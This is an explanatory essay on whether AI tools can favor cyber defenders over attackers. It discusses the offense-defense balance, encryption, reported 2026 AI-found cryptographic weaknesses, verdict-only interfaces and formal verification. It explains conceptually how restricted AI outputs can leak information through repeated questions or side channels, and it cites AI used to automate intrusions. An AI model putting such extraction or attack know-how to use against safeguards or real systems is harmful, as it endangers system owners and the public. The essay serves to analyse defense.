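# Can an AI capability be made intrinsically asymmetric between defensive and offensive use?

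## Dual use and what would count as a built-in defensive advantage

A tool or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in computer programs can help a program's owner fix them, but it can also show an intruder where to break in. Researchers disagree about whether a designer could change this so that defenders gain much more than attackers even when both have the system.

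A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in a cryptographic scheme, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability to do something unauthorized, such as reading another person's files. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The software's owner and an intruder both start by discovering a vulnerability. The owner then has to write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every machine that runs the program. The intruder has to turn the vulnerability into an exploit and find one unpatched machine. An AI system may help with any of these tasks, but not necessarily with all of them equally.

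The offense-defense balance is how much attackers gain, compared with defenders, from a technology in a given setting. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah's *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the idea to military strategy and international relations, where scholars use it to judge how likely a conflict is. It is commonly expressed as the ratio of what the attacker must spend to succeed to what the defender must spend to prevent it. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 blog essay, gives the invented example of an invader who wants half of a mountainous country and has to spend three times what the country spends on defense. The balance is 3:1, which favors the defender. If the invader wants the whole country, the balance drops to 1:1 because the country's small population cannot cover all the ground.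 For a neighbor with an exposed coast, the balance against the same invader is 1:2. Because the ratio depends on the attacker, the target and the attacker's aim, it makes little sense to speak of a technology's balance without specifying them.

### Where a defensive advantage can come from

A defender's advantage can come from what the model can do, which outputs its interface allows, who may use it, or conditions in the world around it.

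The model's abilities come first because everything else acts on them. A model could, in principle, be good at writing patches and poor at writing exploits, but making it narrow is not enough to achieve this. Corsi and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. They list both the discovery of new treatments and the design of harmful biological agents among the uses of that kind of skill. A narrow ability favors defense only if defenders need it more than attackers do.

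The interface determines whether a user receives a long explanation from a model or a single word. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the deliberately silly example of a picture-recognition system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is. The post attributes this safety to the engineer who built the system around the model. Corsi and colleagues also list simple interaction as something that can limit misuse, but add that it may also make a system less useful for legitimate work. How much protection it gives depends on the question, since even a yes or no answer about a bank's software may still be harmful.

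Controlling who may use a system gives defenders a different kind of advantage. Some developers restrict certain products to vetted organizations, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks that more than 100 experts helped prepare. This approach, called differential access, gives defenders a capability earlier or more fully than everyone else, and it works as long as attackers lack an equivalent. In a chapter titled *Differential Technology Development*, Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg surveys past attempts to ban or control technologies. He finds that controls tend to fail when a technology is cheap, portable and hard to monitor, and when people have strong reasons to want it. Software often meets all of these conditions.

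Finally, whether defenders gain an advantage depends on conditions in the world, such as how fast patches spread and how much money defenders have. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, observes that defenders can also use the capabilities that help attackers, such as understanding code and searching tirelessly. But it adds that under-resourced organizations running old systems face stronger attackers and cannot absorb the new defenses. Bengio and colleagues write that AI tools have no standard methods of quality assurance, so defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt them, while attackers can work with a tool that sometimes fails.

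A built-in asymmetry is a defensive advantage that comes from what a system can do or output, whoever is using it. Only the model's abilities and the limits of its interface can supply one. Access rules and world conditions may well matter more in practice, but they are not properties of the design, and a change of customers or circumstances can remove the advantage they provide without any change to the system.

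A built-in advantage can still be removed. Corsi and colleagues treat the ease of modifying a system as a separate factor. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can discard the interface and try to train back an ability that the developer left out. An output limit therefore holds only where the developer, or someone the developer trusts, keeps control of the running system.

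### The equal-access test

A simple comparison separates built-in advantages from the others: give attacker and defender the same system, and see which of them gains more. This is the equal-access test. It can be written with the cost ratio. Suppose an attack costs *x* and the matching defense costs *y*, so that the balance is *x*/*y*. A new system, available to both sides, makes attack cheaper by a factor *a* and defense cheaper by a factor *d*. The new balance is

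(*x*/*a*) / (*y*/*d*) = (*x*/*y*) × (*d*/*a*).

The system favors defense if *d* is larger than *a*, and attack if *d* is smaller. If the two are equal, the balance doesn't change, however powerful the system is. This holds for any starting balance. Suppose the balance is 3:1 in defenders' favor, and a system cuts the cost of attack to a fifth and the cost of defense to a half. The balance becomes 3 × 2/5, or 1.2:1. Defenders are still ahead, but the system fails the test because it has helped attackers more.

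A door lock has a built-in defensive advantage because a householder gains more from it than a burglar does. Once the householder fits it, every attempt to enter the house becomes slower and riskier. A burglar with the same lock can only fit it to their own door or practice on it. The lock does not have to be unbreakable to have this advantage. Michael Nielsen remarks in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that the locks on a house will not stop a determined burglar but are still well worth having. Encryption is the standard digital counterpart of the lock.

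If the burglar and the householder are both given a lock-picking manual, the burglar can use it the same night on any door with a kind of lock it covers. The householder learns that the lock is weak, which is useful, but is no safer until they buy and fit a better one. The burglar gains more in that setting, so the manual fails the test. If householders could replace a bad lock within the hour, the result might reverse even though the manual was the same. The advantage would then come from how quickly locks can be replaced, which is a fact about the setting and not the manual. The test therefore has to hold the setting fixed, because we would learn nothing about either object by comparing a lock in a careful town with a manual in a careless one.

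Measuring the gain is harder with AI systems than with locks. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI security agents and European product-security law, cites a trial that comes close to an equal-access comparison, in which AI agents attacked and defended across 23 contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Under a stricter standard, which required defenders to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

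The paper describes this outcome as an equilibrium between the two sides. That claim is too strong, because failing to detect a difference in 23 contests does not establish that there is none. The first pair of percentages is also not directly comparable, since writing a patch and gaining a foothold are different achievements. The trial is more useful as a warning that the result depends on how a successful defense is defined. The same agents looked clearly better at defense under the looser definition but no better under the stricter one, which the operator of a hospital network would presumably want.

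### Neutrality, context and the choice of technologies

Corsi and colleagues hold that advanced AI is largely neutral. They argue that its potential for offense or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and is not intrinsic to the technology. For example, pattern recognition can detect anomalies on a network, but it can also help design attacks that avoid detection. A system may favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. They allow for "some notable exceptions" but don't specify them at that point.

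Attackers and defenders can be unevenly matched even when the technology itself favors neither. The same paper argues that offensive uses often have an advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Defenders have to detect subtle anomalies, keep adapting and make their measures work across many systems. A tool that multiplies both sides' efforts by the same amount can leave this imbalance unchanged. Any built-in defensive advantage would have to be large enough to noticeably reduce it.

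Their position is most persuasive for general-purpose models, which have broad skills and can answer in any form the user likes. It is less clear how far it applies to a system its designer has deliberately restricted. Their own list of factors includes output limits and the complexity of interaction, both of which the designer decides. A reader could accept that the underlying model is neutral and still think the finished system need not be.

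In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the person requesting the email doesn't need to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology, where most of a would-be attacker's questions are ordinary questions about laboratory work, and about disinformation, where an attacker can ask for accurate summaries and add the misleading context later.

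Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses should mainly be placed where attackers use the outputs. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses. They make a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The essay originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They accepted the point, but added that refusing to generate any nudity is still a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers. Blocking a whole category can be reasonable when few legitimate uses are lost, but refusing to write any emails would block far too many.

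Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, since they say that aligning models is not useless. The dispute is over how many cases resemble the phishing email.

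Their argument counts heavily against any design that has to guess the user's purpose. It has less force against a design that gives every user the same restricted output without guessing. Its designers must instead find an output that defenders can use and attackers mostly cannot. The essay's early 2024 estimate that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection is now dated. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's report from November 2025 of an attacker who had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. That case did not involve an open model, so it does not refute the estimate directly, but it shows how quickly these abilities were growing. The argument about missing context does not depend on the estimate.

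A third group of writers focuses more on the choice among technologies than on any single model. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose that governments and funders delay technologies that increase risk and advance those that reduce it, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002. The risk-reducing technologies may be defensive, such as vaccines; safety technologies, which make another technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a power plant; or substitutes, which do the same job at lower risk. In the 2024 journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the group judges that people can "sometimes" foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives.

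Timing and built-in asymmetry are easy to confuse. A vaccine does more good if it arrives before an epidemic than after it, and that extra benefit comes from timing. But the proposal also rests on the assumption that some technologies favor protection more than others, since otherwise nobody could say which to advance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, makes this assumption explicit in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on what he calls decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants tools that are "naturally more effective" for building and protecting than for destruction, and that keep people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. In effect, he wants technologies that pass the equal-access test. His examples include air filtering, pocket devices that detect airborne viruses, and openly published instructions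 for making vaccines. Most of them do one protective job, so they are closer to the lock than to a general-purpose model.

Even protective devices can be hard to classify. Nielsen notes that many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines can help an attacker who gives them to one population and withholds them from another, although Nielsen thinks they clearly reduce risk on balance. The Course Correct goes further and argues that a technology need not have any intrinsic balance between offense and defense. In its invented example, a country builds impenetrable border walls against one rival, and a second rival with biological weapons no longer has to fear that an epidemic will spread back across the border.

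These objections apply most strongly to claims about war and peace between states, where it may be unclear who the attacker is and each side reacts to the other's defenses. They apply less to a program's owner and an intruder, whose roles are fixed. There, researchers can ask whether a particular system helps one of them more, provided they state the measure of success in advance.

Governments have to act while the question is open. Bengio and colleagues write that the methods behind strong defensive systems, such as automated vulnerability discovery, also underpin the tools of attack, so broad restrictions could slow the spread of defenses. They write that policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance" by encouraging rapid response and supporting open research where it helps defense, along with "safeguards that limit the uncontrolled proliferation of offensive capabilities". They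 add that the outcome depends in part on "choices about model access, research funding, and deployment standards". Model access and research funding concern who gets a capability and what gets built. Deployment standards could also cover what a system can return to its users, which would make system design part of the policy.

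## Encryption: cheap to use and costly to break

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is the clearest working case of a built-in asymmetry, because breaking it takes vastly more work than using it, even if the user and the attacker have the same computers and know how the method works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs made it a design rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still follow this rule, which works much like an equal-access test for every new cipher.

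### Keys and one-way functions

A secret key is a string of random bits, each 0 or 1. The sender's computer uses the key to scramble the message by a fixed procedure, called a cipher, and the receiver's computer uses the same key to unscramble it. An outsider who intercepts the scrambled text can try one key after another until a sensible message appears. A key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values. Adding one bit doubles that number, because each old key can be extended with either a 0 or a 1.

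A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An outsider trying them one by one has to test half of them on average, or about 1.7 × 10^38. At a trillion guesses a second, that takes about 5 × 10^18 years, roughly 400 million times the age of the universe.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at a trillion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 10 hours |
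| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 19,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5 × 10^18 years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 2 × 10^57 years |

A longer key adds little work for the user. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of this kind, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Doubling the key length therefore adds about 40% to the user's work and multiplies the outsider's search by 2^128. The 1977 US standard used 56-bit keys, which proved too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found such a key in less than three days.

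General progress in computing, when shared equally, has tended to favor whoever holds the key. If both sides get machines a million times faster, encrypting a message and guessing its key each take a millionth of the time, and the ratio between them stays the same. But the user can then add 20 bits to the key, which multiplies the search by slightly more than a million and adds almost no work to encrypting.

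Two strangers, such as a shopper and an online store, cannot use a shared secret key if they have had no private way to agree on one. Their computers rely on a one-way function, which is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. More exactly, a function *f* is one-way if a computer can quickly calculate *f*(*x*) from any *x*, but every efficient method, given *f*(*x*) for a randomly chosen *x*, has at most a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. A chance is negligible if, for every fixed number *c*, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as the input's length *n* grows.

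Multiplying prime numbers is the usual candidate for an operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, and finding the two primes from 3,233 takes a little longer. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer still multiplies them almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time. Public-key encryption also needs a trapdoor, a secret fact that makes the reverse step easy for anyone who knows it. In RSA, the trapdoor is the pair of primes. The person who holds them publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a private key that decrypts. Web browsers typically use public-key methods to agree on a secret key with a site, then switch to a faster cipher such as AES.

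Attackers have better methods against RSA than trying every key, so adding a bit to an RSA key does not double their work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 128-bit secret key against ordinary computers. Breaking RSA without the key still takes vastly more computation than using it, but how much more depends on what mathematicians have discovered so far.

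### Key holders and outsiders

Encryption favors whoever holds the key, and that may be a criminal. Adam Young and Moti Yung described this problem in a 1996 paper on what they called cryptovirology. A 1989 extortion program had scrambled file names, but analysts could find the method in its code and reverse it. Young and Yung pointed out that a malicious program could instead carry only a public key, which encrypts the files but can't decrypt them. Taking the program apart wouldn't help analysts restore the files, because the extortionist keeps the private key. Modern ransomware, which locks an organization's data and demands payment, works this way.

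The owner of the files is then the one without the key, and would need 5 × 10^18 years to break the encryption. In the door lock example from the previous section, this is like a burglar who has already got in and fits a new lock to keep the householder out. Backups are a good defense, but they don't depend on cryptography. Encryption passes the equal-access test when owners lock their own data to stop others reading it, but fails when an intruder locks the data and the owners need to get back in.

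Encryption also shuts out police officers who have a warrant but no key. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that it was leaving investigators with the legal authority to read evidence but no technical means of doing so. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson et al., 2015), a paper by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, countered that guaranteed government access would make everyone less secure. Many systems delete each conversation's key after use so that someone who later steals a key can't read earlier conversations, and an access rule would work against this practice. Access features would also make many products more complex, which creates vulnerabilities. Whoever stored the access keys would become an exceptionally attractive target. Finally, a company that opened its product to one government would find it hard to refuse the next.

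Experience supports the worry that attackers will target built-in access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network and listened in on about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

Supporters of access have looked for designs that leave the cipher unchanged. In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a conversation as an extra participant. Critics objected that users could then no longer trust the service to tell them who was reading their messages. Much of the disagreement is about whether an institution can guard an extra means of access for decades without losing control of it or abusing it. Longer keys don't help with that, because a thief can use a stolen key of any length.

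Dual_EC_DRBG was apparently an attempt to keep such an advantage for one party. It generates random numbers, which computers use to make keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without searching through the possibilities. NIST included it in a 2006 standard with the backing of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications. The generator relies on two published constants. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that links them, and could use it to predict future output from a small sample. They did not accuse anyone of doing so.

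In 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and later dropped it from its standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security specialist Christopher Soghoian lists backdoors in standards among the practices the leaks revealed.

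US intelligence officials have called an opening of this kind "nobody but us", meaning that they expect no rival to be able to use it. Keeping rivals out is hard. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewall software. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found that the software used Dual_EC_DRBG and that someone had replaced one of the constants in 2012. Because of the generator's structure, that change alone could have let the intruder decrypt customers' connections.

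### The assumptions behind the gap

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proposed key is easy to check, so if P equaled NP, there would also be a way to find the key that is efficient in the theoretical sense, and no function would be one-way. *Quanta Magazine* reported on December 3, 2026 that P versus NP was still open.

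A proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that encryption is safe, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard. A cipher is safe only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo named one possible world Minicrypt, in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Secret-key ciphers would still work there, but strangers could not safely agree on a key over an open line. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) identifies public-key encryption as the part of encryption that depends on shaky mathematical assumptions and that AI might break.

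Cryptographers trust a system largely because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. AI greatly increases the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard cipher. Neither result affected any production system.

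Checking such results can take more expert effort than finding them. The cryptographer Matthew Green's post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running its code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A subtle speed-up like the AES one is harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to check that it proves the theorem that matters.

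In October 2026 AI overturned a much broader assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. The hypothesis was that any method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the paper's central algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

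2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An algorithm with such a running time can still be extremely slow. For example, if the running time were 2^(n/log n), with the logarithm to base 2, the exponent would be about 100 for a thousand variables and about 50,000 for a million. This example is not the running time of the new algorithms. The result leaves P versus NP open, since a polynomial-time algorithm would have to be far faster.

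It also provides no practical way of breaking a deployed system. Mathematicians have had sub-exponential methods for factoring large numbers for decades, and recommended RSA key lengths already allow for them. For a secret-key cipher, an attacker could rewrite the search for the key as a 3-SAT problem, but this adds variables for the cipher's intermediate steps. If the resulting problem has 10,000 variables, the illustrative formula gives about 2^752 steps, far more than trying all 2^128 keys would take.

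In theory, the refutation affects families of ciphers in which the number of basic operations grows only in proportion to the key length. It implies that, for very long keys, the work needed to break them grows more slowly than any fixed exponential. The rule that each added bit doubles the search therefore describes the best attacks known on real ciphers at today's sizes, but does not hold for every cipher at every length. Researchers had relied on the false hypothesis for more than 25 years, which is a reason for some humility about other hardness assumptions, although it is no evidence against a particular one.

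### The December 2026 findings

Five weeks later, on December 2, the NSA, the White House's national cyber director and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, stated that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. In a separate notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption and signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. Eight companies backed the call that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

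On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained the discoveries in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and are as old as the methods, so a software patch that leaves the algorithm in place would presumably not remove them. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

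The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

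Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, because neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the findings merely weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the affected standards completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). Some confirmation comes from Britain, where Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat after the NSA briefed the centre (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies could in principle offer stronger evidence while keeping their methods secret, as Google did when it proved that it had certain quantum circuits without revealing them.

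The secrecy has drawbacks. Soghoian writes that the public and most security experts have had to work from "breadcrumbs", and fears a panicked upgrade that could take down important systems. NIST (2026) issued a statement on December 3, but it did little to help. By Soghoian's account, NIST named no algorithms and expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, but did not appear to address the private disclosures. Naming the affected algorithms would let organizations replace them in a sensible order, but it would also show attackers where to look, which the companies and the government evidently considered the greater danger for now.

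There is also disagreement about whether the research should continue. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, without naming sources, that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It was unclear whether all the companies paused. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed such accounts.

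Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but argues against slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Modern cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades attacking it openly. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making it too. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

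The December findings somewhat support this view. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third group with a similar model might well do the same. But the fear of theft is a reason for caution, because nobody can steal a method that hasn't been worked out. The benefit of a pause depends on how far behind the next group is, and there is no public estimate of that.

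### Why defenders can benefit, and for how long

Finding a weakness in an encryption system helps defenders if they have a better system to move to. Otherwise, they learn only that they are exposed. In this case, they have newer standards to adopt. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the change, including which older standards organizations should leave and which newer ones should replace them. The transition was under way before the AI findings because a large quantum computer could break the main public-key systems in use.

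Even so, a model that finds mathematical weaknesses does not obviously pass the equal-access test, for the same reason as the lock-picking manual. An attacker can use a practical attack at once, while a defender may need years to replace software and hardware. Defenders' present advantage comes from who has access and when. As far as is publicly known, the companies found the weaknesses first and told the government before telling anyone else.

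Some of the damage is also permanent, because new encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of June 2026, warns that adversaries may collect American data now and decrypt it once they have large quantum computers. The NSA states in its December notice that such collection is already happening.

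The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for this situation. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years that the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until an attack becomes practical. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

some data will be exposed while it still matters, provided that someone has recorded it. Suppose medical records must stay private for 10 years, a hospital needs 4 years to migrate, and an attack arrives in 8. The sum is 14, so the hospital is already late. Even an instant migration would not protect records that an adversary copied yesterday. The December findings may have shortened *z*, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

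Digital signatures, which show who sent a message or issued a piece of software, are less exposed to attackers who record data now to break later, because a forger generally has to act while others still accept the old standard. The federal deadlines are consistent with this difference. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the June order requires agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031, with the whole migration due by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. It quotes a security executive who expects the most trouble at critical infrastructure operators and other organizations short of money and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating years before many of these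 organizations.

The replacements also rest on unproved assumptions. On November 30 Anthropic published AI-assisted research on lattices, the regular grids of points whose mathematics underlies two of the main post-quantum standards. According to the companies' joint statement, the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this work. Goldwasser writes that the published attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems and does not improve any known attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. Otto reports that Anthropic nevertheless said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. The NSA has kept both in its guidance. Buyers now have good reason to choose equipment whose algorithms they can replace again.

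In a July passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Green thinks the timing is fortunate because the world is choosing new public-key standards just as AI becomes good at attacking them, so weak candidates can fail before anyone depends on them. Green makes an exception if AI undermines all of the hard problems, or if we turn out to live in Minicrypt, a world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Digital signatures could survive in Minicrypt because they need only one-way functions. But there would be no public-key encryption standard to migrate to, and two people who wanted to communicate privately would have to arrange a secret key in advance, in person or through someone they both trust.

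## Systems that return only a verdict or a proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have to guard their December findings because a reader could learn from them how to attack real systems. A designer could instead limit what a model can return to anyone. A verdict-only output is a yes or no, a score or a certificate, with no explanation or method. The hope is that defenders can act on such an answer but attackers can't do much with it.

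The user submits an artifact, such as a program, and a claim about it, such as "no input can make this program crash". The model works on the claim on the developer's own servers, where it may take the program apart, try out inputs and write long arguments. A separate program, much simpler than the model, then reads the result, passes on an answer in a fixed format and discards everything else. Without this step, the model could include an explanation in its answer. The developer deletes the model's working notes or restricts access to them.

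Honest users have to take a bare yes or no on trust. A certificate is more useful to them because it contains evidence they can check with their own software. But it is also longer, so it could reveal more.

### How much an answer can reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and *n* answers of *k* bits each can form at most 2^(nk) different sequences. The user learns about what the system keeps hidden only through the sequence they receive, so the answers reveal at most *nk* bits about it, even if the user chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. If the secret is equally likely to be any of *N* possibilities, the user's chance of naming it correctly after *n* answers is at most 2^(nk)/*N*.

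For example, a bicycle lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible settings, or about 13.3 bits. Someone who has forgotten the code might need anywhere from 14 to 10,000 yes-or-no answers to find it, depending on how many codes each answer rules out.

| What each yes or no is about | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the whole code is right | 10,000 |
| Whether one chosen digit is right | 40 |
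| Whether the code is above a chosen number | 14 |

When the lock confirms each digit separately, the owner needs at most ten tries for each of the four positions. When it compares the code with a chosen number, each answer halves the remaining possibilities. Every answer in the table is a single bit, but a "no" to a whole-code guess rules out only one code in 10,000. Longer answers make the search faster still. If the lock showed which of the four digits were correct after each try, the owner could find the code by trying just the ten codes 0000, 1111 and so on up to 9999.

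The bound is therefore a maximum, and how close users get to it depends on which questions they may ask. A system that answers any yes-or-no question offers little protection, because a user could ask whether the first letter of the hidden explanation comes before N, then keep asking similar questions until they had the whole text, at about five questions per letter. A designer can prevent this by making the system accept only claims from a short, fixed list.

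The bound holds only if *k* also covers everything else the user can observe, including error messages and response time. In 2002 the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed that some systems revealed the contents of encrypted messages one byte at a time by indicating whether each message they received was correctly formatted. Their designers had considered this signal an error report rather than an answer.

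Even a perfectly enforced bound limits only the number of bits the system reveals, not the damage they can do. A thief with a list of stolen passwords needs only one bit per password to learn which still work. The designer therefore also has to choose claims whose answers are worth more to defenders than to attackers.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, comes closest to meeting that condition. Suppose *X* is the set of inputs that a program might receive, and *S*(*x*) means that the program handles input *x* without crashing. The claim to prove is

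for every *x* in *X*, *S*(*x*).

A proof covers every input a program accepts, whereas a test checks one input at a time. Even a program that accepts only ten-byte inputs has 2^80 of them, far too many to try.

Such a proof mainly serves the people who rely on the program. Its owner can stop looking for that kind of flaw, and its users can install it with more confidence. An intruder with the same proof learns only that one way in does not exist. Criminals could also verify their own malicious programs, but they would gain less, since an intruder can usually fail many times and keep trying. Formal verification therefore passes the equal-access test more easily than most uses of AI in security. The proof is safe to publish because of what it establishes. The bound of *nk* bits has little to do with this, since a proof can run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

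Proofs could also reduce defenders' dependence on fast patching, because a vulnerability that a proof has ruled out doesn't need a patch. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an essay from Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, argues that if AI can automate verification, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tried this at a large scale in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers use libraries as ready-made parts, for example to unpack compressed files, so a flaw in one can affect thousands of programs.

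The team started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which feeds open-source programs huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned these tests into mathematical claims that the compiled programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. The work took a few weeks.

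OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. Nobody could review that much text by hand, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again. The checker, a small program that people have verified separately, gives users protection against a mistaken model that they don't get from a bare verdict.

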